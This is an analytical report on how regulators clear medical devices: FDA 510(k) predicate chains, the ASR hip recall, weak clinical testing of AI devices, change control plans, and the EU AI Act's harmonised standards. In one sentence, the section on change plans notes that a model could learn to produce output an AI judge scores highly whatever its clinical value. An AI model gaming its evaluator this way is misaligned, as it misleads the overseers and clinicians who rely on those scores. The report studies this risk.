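Firms have a strong reason to find a predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined 168 AI devices from 2024 and found a median review time of 151 days for 510(k), which requires a predicate, and 372 days for De Novo, which does not. A firm may therefore tell the FDA that its product closely resembles an older device, even while marketing it to customers as new.

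### How small differences add up

Suppose each device in a chain differs by 2% from its predecessor on some property, always in the same direction. After ten steps, the difference from the original is:

1.02^10 ≈ 1.22

The last device differs from the first by 22%, although no reviewer compared two devices that differed by more than 2%. After 35 steps, the property would have doubled.

The steps can also be too small to measure. If the original device misses 10% of tumours and each successor misses 2% more than the one before, the second device misses 10.2% and the last 12.2%. A study would need about 356,000 patients with tumours for each device to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need about 3,200 for each to detect the difference between the first and the last. A firm could conceivably run the second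 study but not the first, so more careful comparisons with the predicate would not stop this drift, whereas a comparison with the original device or a fixed limit could.

This example may overstate the problem. If each change is as likely to be an improvement as a setback, the typical difference after ten steps is only about 6%. Firms also compete to make better products, so the changes could be mostly improvements. But the same arithmetic could apply to any rule that compares a product with its predecessor, perhaps including the "safe reference model" in the EU code for general-purpose AI.

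*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reports that the FDA has never clearly defined "intended use" and "indications for use". As a result, firms have obtained clearance for heavily altered or even novel devices as equivalents of established ones. The study also cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices have a predicate that was recalled.

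### The ancestry of the DePuy ASR hip

In a metal-on-metal hip replacement, a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Surgeons hoped that large versions would wear more slowly and dislocate less often, and they implanted more than a million metal-on-metal joints worldwide, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made one range of these joints, the ASR. The range's total hip replacement, the ASR XL, entered the US market through 510(k).

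Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's predicates, the predicates of those predicates, and so on, and found 95 different devices. The number is so large partly because a firm could claim equivalence to several earlier devices, or to parts of them. This is a poor way to assess a hip implant, since wear depends on how the ball and cup work together. Each part can resemble one in an earlier device even if nobody has tested the combination in patients.

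Some of the older devices were also a poor basis for comparison. Ardaugh and colleagues note that many predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison, have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons have stopped using some of them because of poor results.

DePuy introduced the first ASR product in 2003. The ASR shed tiny metal particles as it wore. *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes patients who developed unexplained pain, some of whom had high levels of metal in their blood. In 2007, Australia's joint registry, which records how often surgeons replace an implant, reported a high replacement rate for the ASR. It repeated the warning in 2008, and the registry for England and Wales reported the same problem in 2009. DePuy recalled the product in 2010.

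The most useful product evidence therefore came from patients who already had the implant. A trial before sale would have tested the new combination of parts. A short trial might also have missed the problem, because some failures took years to appear, but the FDA could have required longer follow-up. The 510(k) route was open to the ASR XL only because of a transitional rule. High-risk types of device already on sale before 1976 could keep using the route until the FDA specifically required premarket approval for them. It did so for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016, 40 years after Congress passed the law.

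The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, whether the 510(k) route optimally protected patients and promoted innovation. In July 2011, the institute's committee answered that the route lacked the legal basis to be a reliable screen for the safety and effectiveness of moderate-risk devices and could not be turned into one, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011). The committee advised the FDA to design a replacement that combined clearance before sale with better monitoring afterwards.

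The committee objected that a finding of equivalence could not show whether devices on the market were safe, but it did not conclude that they were unsafe. The FDA was open to changes but kept the route.

### AI devices whose predicates had no AI

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices had a non-AI device in the first generation of predicates. For some radiology and haematology devices, the most recent predicate with any AI dated from 2001, long before modern image-recognition networks.

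They also found that the AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of products for intensive care, identifies three products, including one that checks the position of breathing tubes on X-rays, whose predicates were meant for different conditions, body parts or types of image. This matters more for AI than for many other products, because training a network to find bleeding in brain scans does not teach it anything about breathing tubes, even if products for both tasks fit the same broad description of software that analyses medical images.

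By 2024, most predicates did use AI. The 2025 study of that year's devices found 141 different predicates, of which 91 used AI, and their median age was 2.2 years. At that pace, ten steps in a chain would take about 22 years. Recent predicates are technically closer to the new device, but their problems have had less time to appear. The first registry warning about the ASR came about four years after its introduction, so a firm that cited it as a predicate after two years would have seen no such warning.

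A De Novo decision can give a chain of clearances a sounder basis, because the FDA examines the first device in its own right and sets controls, such as required tests, for later ones. In 2018, it granted De Novo status to software that alerts stroke teams when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. Alshahrani found that 85 later clearances, from 27 groups of manufacturers, used the device category this decision created. If the FDA chose good tests for the first device, dozens of firms have had to produce good evidence, but weak tests could have let just as many rely on weak evidence.

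### How firms tested cleared AI devices

In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022), Wu, Wu and colleagues described their review of the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices it authorised between 2015 and 2020. Firms had tested 126 of the devices only retrospectively, on data collected before anyone used the device. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study. Such a study collects data while the device is in use and can show, for example, that doctors rely on it in ways its maker did not intend.

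The summaries also left out basic facts. For 93 devices, they did not report testing at more than one site. They gave no sample size for 59 devices, and the median for the rest was only 300. Only 17 summaries reported how well the device worked for different groups of patients, such as men and women.

Wu and colleagues then showed why testing at several hospitals matters. They trained three versions of a model to detect collapsed lungs, each on chest X-rays from a different US hospital. The models performed substantially worse on patients from the other hospitals. They also compared accuracy for white and Black patients at a Boston hospital, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap was 0.024 for the model trained there but 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. A firm that tested its product only at the hospital where it was trained could miss both problems.

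Later studies covered many more devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined every AI device on the FDA's list up to August 2024. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covered only radiology devices. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze the summaries and checked a sample of its answers against those of human reviewers.

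| Study | Devices | Reported clinical testing | Reported prospective testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | Not given | 3% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 56% | 6% |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 | 29% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | 54% | About 10% |

The figures for clinical testing vary widely, probably partly because the researchers defined it differently and partly because radiology differs from other fields. The summaries are also incomplete. Windecker and colleagues found 505 devices with a clinical study, but the summaries gave no study design for 259 of them, so some of those studies may have been prospective. Full submissions often run to hundreds of pages, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen much better evidence than is public. Still, the summaries explicitly stated that firms had done no clinical study for 218 of the 903 devices.

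Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries mentioning tests at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share mentioning prospective tests stayed at about 10%. Congress did not change the standard of substantial equivalence over that period, so the route evidently allows for better evidence. Testing stored images from more hospitals is fairly cheap, whereas a prospective study takes longer and does little more to help a firm show equivalence.

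Sivakumar and colleagues found that only 56 of the 717 radiology devices had been tested with human users, although doctors use most of these products to help them reach their own conclusions. Even a good measurement of the software's accuracy doesn't show whether a busy radiologist will notice its mistakes. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had a similar weakness, because they left out the alarms that would compete for a pilot's attention.

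Evidence about patients' health is scarcer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as survival or serious illness. This is probably an undercount, since the team found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries and could have missed ones that hospitals ran later. A survival trial would be excessive for software that only makes a scan less grainy, but many of the devices are meant to influence diagnosis, and three is a very low number for such a group.

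### Whether weak evidence leads to recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that firms had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

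That association is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that they sell more units, so more users can find faults.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues used, gives weaker support. Firms had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap shrank once the researchers accounted for other differences. For a typical radiology product that combined software with hardware, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7%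 with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Hardware seems to matter more, since firms recalled 12.1% of products that included it and 2.1% of standalone software.

Li and colleagues found that, at any given time, a device whose predicate had a history of recalls was about 6.5 times as likely to receive its first report of a malfunction or injury as one whose predicate had none. Clinically tested devices had less than half the usual rate of first reports. Li and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and differences in how widely devices are used could explain part of the link with recalls. A widely used scanner will attract more reports than a rarely used program, and so will the older scanner that served as its predicate. The result is still a good reason for the FDA to examine a device more closely when its predicate has a history of recalls.

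### The case for the route

Most new devices are modest changes to old ones. If a firm improves the casing of a thermometer, a new clinical trial would be expensive and probably yield no new information. The 510(k) route lets the firm concentrate on what has changed. The FDA's standard fee for a 510(k) is also much lower, at 4.5% of the fee for premarket approval, compared with 30% for De Novo.

Delay can also harm patients, because they can't benefit from a useful device until it is approved. Pilot (2011) defended 510(k) on similar grounds in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Pilot argued that increasingly burdensome US regulation was already driving research and development to Europe and elsewhere.

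Defenders can also point out that recalls are uncommon. Lee and colleagues estimated that about 92% of AI devices would go five years without one. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

These figures are reassuring about visible failures, such as software that crashes or a scanner that overheats, but less so about wrong diagnoses. If a program misses a small tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and when it is found months later, nobody may connect the delay with the software. A low recall rate could therefore mean either that the product works well or that hospitals have no good way to notice when it doesn't. The ASR's problems became clear because national registries counted replacement operations, but missed diagnoses are much harder to count.

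### The FDA's attempts to improve the comparison

The FDA has narrowed firms' choice of predicates in stages. In 2014, it told firms they could not take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. In 2018, it proposed steering firms towards predicates no more than ten years old, after finding that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on older ones.

Draft guidance from September 2023 went further. It recommended that firms choose a predicate that:

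- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods
- has performed at least as safely and as well as expected
- has no unresolved safety problems linked to its design or use
- has never had a recall linked to its design.

The draft also asked firms to explain their choice of predicate in the public summary. These recommendations would make it harder to copy a known failure, though a firm could still use a weaker predicate if it had no better option. They would do little about gradual drift, because every predicate in a chain could satisfy all four even if each device was slightly worse than the last.

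The Safety and Performance Based Pathway, which the FDA set up in 2019, deals with drift more directly. For certain well-understood types of device, the FDA publishes performance criteria and often the methods for testing them. A firm can show that its product meets these criteria instead of testing it against a predicate. The firm must still name a predicate and show that the intended use and basic technology are similar. Every firm faces the same limit, so a series of ten devices, each 2% worse than the one before, cannot end up below it.

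The FDA has mostly chosen familiar products, such as urinary catheters, bone screws and sutures, where engineers already agree on what to measure. AI diagnostic software would be harder to include. The FDA would need test images from many hospitals and would have to keep them secret so that firms could not train on them. It would also have to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable and raise that standard as the software improved. Otherwise, firms could keep meeting an old pass mark long after much better performance had become possible.

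## Recognised standards and pre-approved change plans for medical AI

Fixed pass marks work for catheters and bone screws partly because engineers have already written standards for testing them. The FDA accepts outside standards for many other devices too, whichever route a firm takes to market. A newer option lets firms get planned updates to AI products approved before the products are sold, along with the tests those updates must pass.

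### How a declaration replaces test data

US law lets the FDA recognise all or part of a standard written by an outside body. A firm may then declare that its device conforms, often without submitting the supporting data. The FDA explains in *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) that it recognises a particular edition of a standard, and sometimes only some of its clauses. Firms have made the mistake of using an edition the FDA did not recognise or relying on a clause it had left out.

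A firm must finish testing before it submits a declaration of conformity to a recognised standard, and falsifying the declaration is illegal. It also can't declare conformity if it departs from the recognised text. A firm that adapts a test to suit its device better can still cite the standard, but the FDA then recommends that it submit the underlying data. Improving the test therefore creates extra work that a competitor using the standard test avoids.

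How much a declaration saves depends on how precise the standard is.

| What the standard sets | What the firm normally submits with its declaration |
|---|---|
| A test method and a pass mark | Nothing more |
| A test method only | The pass mark it chose and a summary of results |
| A pass mark only | Supporting documents, but not the full test report |
| Neither | The complete test report |

ISO 14971, one of the two best-known standards for medical software, is a fairly general standard for risk management. A firm lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how harmful each problem is, reduces the risks, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using a level it sets itself. The FDA uses ISO 14971 as an example of a standard too broad for it to accept a firm's declaration of conformity alone, so it recommends a summary report with test results.

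IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning and design to testing and maintenance. It sorts software into three classes by how much harm a failure could do, much like the levels in DO-178C. The consultancy Innolitics wrote in *2018 FDA Guidance* (2018) that US firms were increasingly declaring conformity to IEC 62304.

A firm that makes software to detect bleeding in brain scans could follow both standards and still not know how many bleeds the software is allowed to miss, or how many hospitals its test scans should come from. Following the standards mostly produces evidence about the firm's processes. The FDA acknowledges that they usually satisfy only part of a submission's requirements, so the evidence about accuracy has to come from elsewhere.

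### When the accepted edition falls behind

Under the old EU device directives, a firm gained a presumption of conformity by following the edition of a standard that the European Commission had cited. For ISO 14971, that was the European edition of 2012, whose main text dated from 2007. ISO published a new edition in December 2019. The Commission updated its list of cited standards in March 2020 but kept the 2012 edition, which was still listed when the Medical Device Regulation replaced the main directive in May 2021. The Commission cited the 2019 edition under that Regulation in May 2022, 29 months after ISO published it.

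For a while, firms therefore had to deal with both the 2012 and 2019 editions. The 2012 edition carried the legal benefit, but the directive also required firms to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which implied using the 2019 edition. A common solution was to run one process based on the 2019 edition and keep a table showing that it also covered the 2012 edition. This was manageable because the basic steps had not changed. The new edition mainly defined "benefit" and gave more detailed requirements for collecting information after sale, so the delay probably affected firms' paperwork more than patients' safety.

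The cited edition did not fully match the law either, and its annexes listed seven points on which the standard differed from the directives. For example, the standard let firms disregard negligible risks, while the directives called for reducing all risks as far as possible. A firm that read only the main text could have overestimated what its compliance covered.

IEC 62304 is a better example of lock-in. The Commission had cited the 2006 edition, which did not require firms to test the complete system for software in the lowest-risk class. A 2015 amendment added that requirement, but the Commission never cited the amendment under the old directives. For almost six years, a firm could keep the presumption of conformity without doing a test that the standard's committee considered necessary. It is unclear how many firms skipped the test, and many would have done it anyway for commercial reasons.

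When the FDA recognises a new edition of a standard, it sets a date after which it will stop accepting declarations of conformity to the old one. It recognised the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 almost immediately, so US firms could get credit for using it from the start, and it accepted the previous edition until December 2022. Aviation regulators set no such end date for DO-178B.

Even during a transition period, if a revised standard deals with a safety problem relevant to a device under review, the FDA may ask the firm to meet that part of the standard or address the problem another way. Devices already on the market keep their clearance when an old edition expires, and they can still serve as predicates. But a firm that compares a new device with one of them cannot rely on a declaration of conformity to the expired edition.

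This arrangement works only if the FDA keeps its list of recognised standards up to date, because it does not recognise revisions automatically. It usually updates the list at least twice a year. It can also withdraw recognition from a standard that is "no longer appropriate", though FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Two New Guidance Documents on Voluntary Consensus Standards* noted that the agency's draft guidance gave no criteria for deciding this.

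Writing a specific edition of a standard into a regulation makes that edition harder to replace. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, a quality management standard for medical device makers, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes. If ISO revises the standard, the FDA will have to amend its regulation before it can require the new edition.

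### Evidence that guidance speeds up approval

Outdated editions of standards are a problem for device types that already have an accepted procedure. Where no procedure exists yet, the first firm waits longer for approval. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* compares FDA approval times for the first high-risk device of each kind with those for later ones, and finds that the first takes 34% longer, at roughly 28 months compared with 21.

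Earlier research found that being first was an advantage for drugs. In FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern points out that drugs are fairly similar to one another and have decades of regulation behind them. Devices vary much more, so a reviewer with experience of one type may not know what evidence to request for another.

Stern tried to separate two reasons a pioneer could be slow to gain approval, which *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* summarises as uncertainty about how the technology works and uncertainty about what an application should contain. Stern found that published guidance mattered much more than the technology's novelty, which suggests that uncertainty about the technology was not the main cause.

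This directly supports the enabling hypothesis, at least on speed. But the FDA chose when to publish guidance, and it may have waited until it had reviewed several devices of a type and knew what to look for, in which case approvals would have become faster anyway. The study also covers only approved devices, so it cannot show how many firms gave up. Its data end in 2007 and concern high-risk devices, while nearly all AI devices have come through the less demanding 510(k) route.

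In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied types of device that the FDA had deregulated, which came closer to testing whether faster approval is safe. Using FDA records, patents and insurance claims, Rogers found more and better new technology, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, and no increase in severe adverse events. These events declined for mature technologies, which Rogers takes as a sign that standards and legal liability can partly replace review before sale. The findings are encouraging for familiar products but less so for diagnostic AI, because its mistakes are harder to count.

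### How a change plan works

The FDA normally reviews a fixed version of a device and requires a new submission if the firm later changes it significantly. This works better for a bone screw than for an AI model that a firm wants to retrain every year. In 2019, the FDA proposed a solution called a predetermined change control plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. The FDA published final guidance for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

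A firm submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of each change the firm intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the model, and releasing the update, with acceptance limits fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that a change plan cover a small number of specific changes, such as retraining the model to make it more accurate, adding support for another scanner or adapting the software to a particular group of patients. The device must keep the same intended use. Test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals, which addresses a weakness that Wu and colleagues found in many earlier submissions. The FDA will also consider automatic updates but suggests that firms set clear boundaries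 for them.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original version finds 85% of misplaced tubes. The plan lets the firm retrain it, then test it on 400 new X-rays that show a misplaced tube. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval for the share found must lie above 85%. A separate limit on false alarms stops the firm from passing by flagging almost everything. Two updates meet that second limit but do differently on the first:

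| Update | Misplaced tubes found | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 368 of 400 (92%) | 89% to 94% | Passes |
| B | 352 of 400 (88%) | 84% to 91% | Fails |

The firm can release update A without a new submission once it has updated the instructions and told users. Update B scored above 85% in the test, but the firm has not shown that it is better than the original. Releasing it anyway would break the plan, and the FDA could seek to seize the product or stop its sale.

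The firm might instead keep retraining and testing until a version passes. A version that is no better than the original has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. After 20 independent attempts with such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. A good protocol therefore has to limit how often the firm can use the same test images.

An update also needs a new submission if the pre-approved plan doesn't cover it. In the FDA's example, the firm uses the same images to train the software to spot collapsed lungs. The software does this as accurately as it finds misplaced feeding tubes, but the firm still needs a new submission because the plan covered only the tubes.

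Congress also limited how much plans can add to the gradual drift that 510(k) allows. When a manufacturer uses an updated device as the predicate for a new one, it must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### A real update to lung-scan software

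Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by IMVARIA staff, describes an update made under that plan. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these are missing, the software uses the first version.

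They tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The first version identified 34 of the 83 and the second 37. Among the other 217 patients, the first correctly ruled out the disease in 188 and the second in 191. These differences could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The update comfortably passed the plan's criteria, which were to meet the same minimum standards as the original device and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

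Ten points is a generous margin for software that originally found only 41% of cases. The plan based the margin on the lower end of the original result's confidence interval, which was 31%. Oddly, a smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and so a looser limit for updates. With four times as many affected patients, the margin would have been about five points. The fixed minimum standards help here because they would stop a series of updates from each losing a little accuracy.

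Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise, because any difference must come from the software. But the scans came from two US centres and dated from 2005 to 2018, so the test provides little evidence about how the software performs on newer scanners or at other hospitals. Both versions also found only about 12% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, who are probably the hardest to diagnose from a scan. A plan that requires an update to be as good as the original gives the firm little reason to fix a weakness the original already had.

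### What a plan holds fixed

A change plan lets a firm modify its model without a new submission, but holds the firm more strictly to the test methods in the plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a firm makes a planned change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The firm then needs a new submission, even though the change itself was planned.

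The FDA has a good reason for this rule, since a firm that could choose its test after seeing the results could make almost any update pass. But the rule still applies if researchers discover a more reliable way to confirm a diagnosis, and the firm can then either keep updating its model under the old test or go back to the FDA to change the plan. The FDA offers a shorter type of 510(k) for some changes to plans, but only where well-established methods exist to evaluate them, so this route is least likely to help with a new method.

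The problem could grow as firms use language models to grade the output of other AI systems. The article *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA, in its guidance on change plans, asks for justified reference standards and protected test data but sets no thresholds for validating such AI judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked how developers should evaluate an AI system that supervises another, but did not settle what evidence a firm needs when an AI judge has selected the update. The article proposes that firms obtain an independent clinical evaluation, which seems sensible because a model could otherwise learn to produce output that the judge scores highly, whatever its clinical value.

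### How many devices have plans

Few firms have used pre-approved change plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorised the first of these in the third quarter of 2023. Firms with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, and the researchers could not identify why others had not.

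Timing is part of the explanation, because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. A plan also takes work to prepare and can complicate the review of the device itself. If the FDA and the firm can't resolve problems with a plan, the FDA may not authorise the device until the firm withdraws the plan. A firm that doesn't expect to update its model soon has little reason to submit one.

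The public record only partly shows how specific the plans are. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of summaries listed the planned changes, 83% reported a protocol, and 72% covered all four elements they looked for. The radiology review scored summaries against the FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from zero to the maximum of eight, with an average of five. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and its summary did not match, and the researchers had to resolve the difference by hand.

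None of the radiology summaries described continuous monitoring of the device or stated how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining, though the full plans may include both. The FDA recommends that firms publish their planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, but its list of items for public summaries does not include monitoring triggers. Hospitals therefore can't easily tell whether a firm has promised to act when its software gets worse, or only reserved the right to update it.

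Europe may adopt a similar system. Many manufacturers there sell a fixed model because an update can require a new assessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The AI Act already allows change plans, and the proposed reform would introduce them for medical devices. But a plan can cover only changes the firm foresees when applying, and the makers of the most innovative systems often can't predict what their next version will need.

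## Harmonised standards for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

Makers of medical software could build on standards such as ISO 14971, which committees had revised for years before most AI products existed. The EU had far fewer standards to draw on when it wrote the AI Act, so the European Commission asked standards bodies to write a new set. The first gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, about 41 months after the original request. It sets out how a firm should organise and record its work, but not how accurate an AI system has to be.

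The standards apply to systems the Act calls high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. A provider of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, for which the Act gives no figure.

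### From the Commission's request to citation

The Commission starts and ends the process, but private bodies write the text:

1. **Request.** In May 2023, a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. It replaced the request in 2025 to match the final Act. The request covers ten areas, from risk management and data to cybersecurity.
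2. **Drafting.** A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes the drafts. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they don't vote or draft.
3. **Enquiry.** The national bodies circulate a draft for comment and vote on it.
4. **Adoption.** CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the final text, which has no special legal effect yet.
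5. **Citation.** The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. The European Commission notes in its FAQ on AI standards that the burden of disproving conformity then falls on authorities. Annex ZA of each standard matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act and so shows the limits of the presumption.

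The Commission reviews the draft standards before they are finished. It told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It calls for reproducible tests and for requirements about a product's design and properties, not a firm's competence or resources. If the Commission applies the checklist strictly, the later standards should lead firms to produce a good deal of product evidence. The first standard was bound to be an exception because it supports a duty that the Act places on the firm itself.

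### How the Act favours the standards

Following a cited standard is voluntary, but the Act makes other methods more expensive. The relevant provisions, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, work as follows:

| Provision | If the provider follows the accepted text | If it uses its own method |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 7 | It lists the harmonised standards it applied | It describes its solutions in detail and lists any other standards it used |
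| Article 41(5), on common specifications | It gains a presumption of conformity | It has to justify that its solution is at least equivalent |
| Article 43(1), on biometric systems | It may assess its own system | It needs a notified body |

Annex IV affects the most firms, because it governs the technical file that every high-risk system needs. A detailed description is a reasonable requirement and may be better safety evidence than a list of standards, but it takes time to write and gives an authority more to question.

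Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can write itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver, or if their standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. A firm that ignores a harmonised standard only has to show that it meets the law, but Article 41(5) would also require a firm that ignores a common specification to show that its method is at least as good. That article has no practical effect for now because, as of February 2026, the Commission had no plans to write any common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

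Under Article 43(1), providers of biometric systems, such as software that identifies people from their faces or infers their emotions, can assess their own systems if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. This is the largest reward for following the standards, and it is available only for biometric systems. A provider that applies the standards only in part, or not at all, must use a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products. The notified body can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests and run its own if it isn't satisfied.

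Firms that follow the standards may therefore face less outside scrutiny of their product evidence. That is fine if the standards contain good tests, because an authority can later check the results against them. But if they mainly require plans and records, a face-recognition company could avoid an independent examination without meeting any fixed limit on errors.

Most other providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as makers of hiring software, can assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard. Following one mainly reduces their paperwork and legal risk.

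### What EN 18286 asks firms to record

The first cited standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a firm uses to make sure it does its work properly. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it three months later through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

The draft that went out for comment in October 2025, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows what kind of evidence the standard produces. A provider has to write down a strategy for complying with the law, which says how it will meet each of the Act's requirements for the system. It also needs procedures for:

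- assigning responsibilities and making sure staff are competent
- designing, checking and testing the system
- managing data and suppliers
- controlling changes to the system
- monitoring the system after sale, reporting serious incidents and correcting faults.

The draft standard defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, while ISO 9001, the best-known general standard on quality management, also counts customers' expectations. The draft is therefore narrower but more useful to an inspector, who checks whether a hiring tool treats applicants lawfully rather than whether it satisfies employers.

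Nearly all of this is process evidence. Suppose two firms sell software that screens job applications. One allows its product to wrongly reject up to 5% of qualified applicants, and the other allows up to 25%. Both write a test plan, run the tests, have a competent person approve the results and keep the records. Both firms' quality management systems could satisfy EN 18286 despite the different limits. Whether 25% is acceptable depends on the Act's accuracy requirement, which has no cited standard yet.

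The procedures in the draft of EN 18286 still have substance, since several kinds of evidence count towards verification, including tests in real conditions, review by independent experts and consultation with people the system might affect. Proper test records also make it easier for an authority to spot a bad product. But the authority can't use the standard to determine how good a product must be to be acceptable.

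The standard also allows new methods. Providers may meet the Act's requirements through cited standards, common specifications, other standards or solutions of their own. The draft gives the example of an AI fall detector manufacturer that uses an in-house method based on a detailed risk assessment. In principle, that firm can adopt a better test as soon as it finds one, without waiting for JTC 21.

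### What the presumption covers

EN 18286 has modest legal reach, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says it "changes everything". Annex ZA ties the standard mainly to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. EN 18286 leaves the substance of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy, to other standards. A provider that follows it still has to show by other means that its system is accurate enough. The provider also can't use EN 18286 to avoid a notified body under Article 43(1), because that option depends on standards for the system itself.

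In its 2025 request, the European Commission describes Article 40 as giving a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but not Article 17. The Commission nevertheless requested a standard for Article 17 and cited it, so it evidently expects that standard to give the presumption too. An authority would probably accept this in practice, but a court might have to settle how strong the presumption is.

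### Why the Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC had already published an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. European standards bodies generally prefer to adopt international standards where they can, and adopting this one would have saved time and helped firms that sell in several regions.

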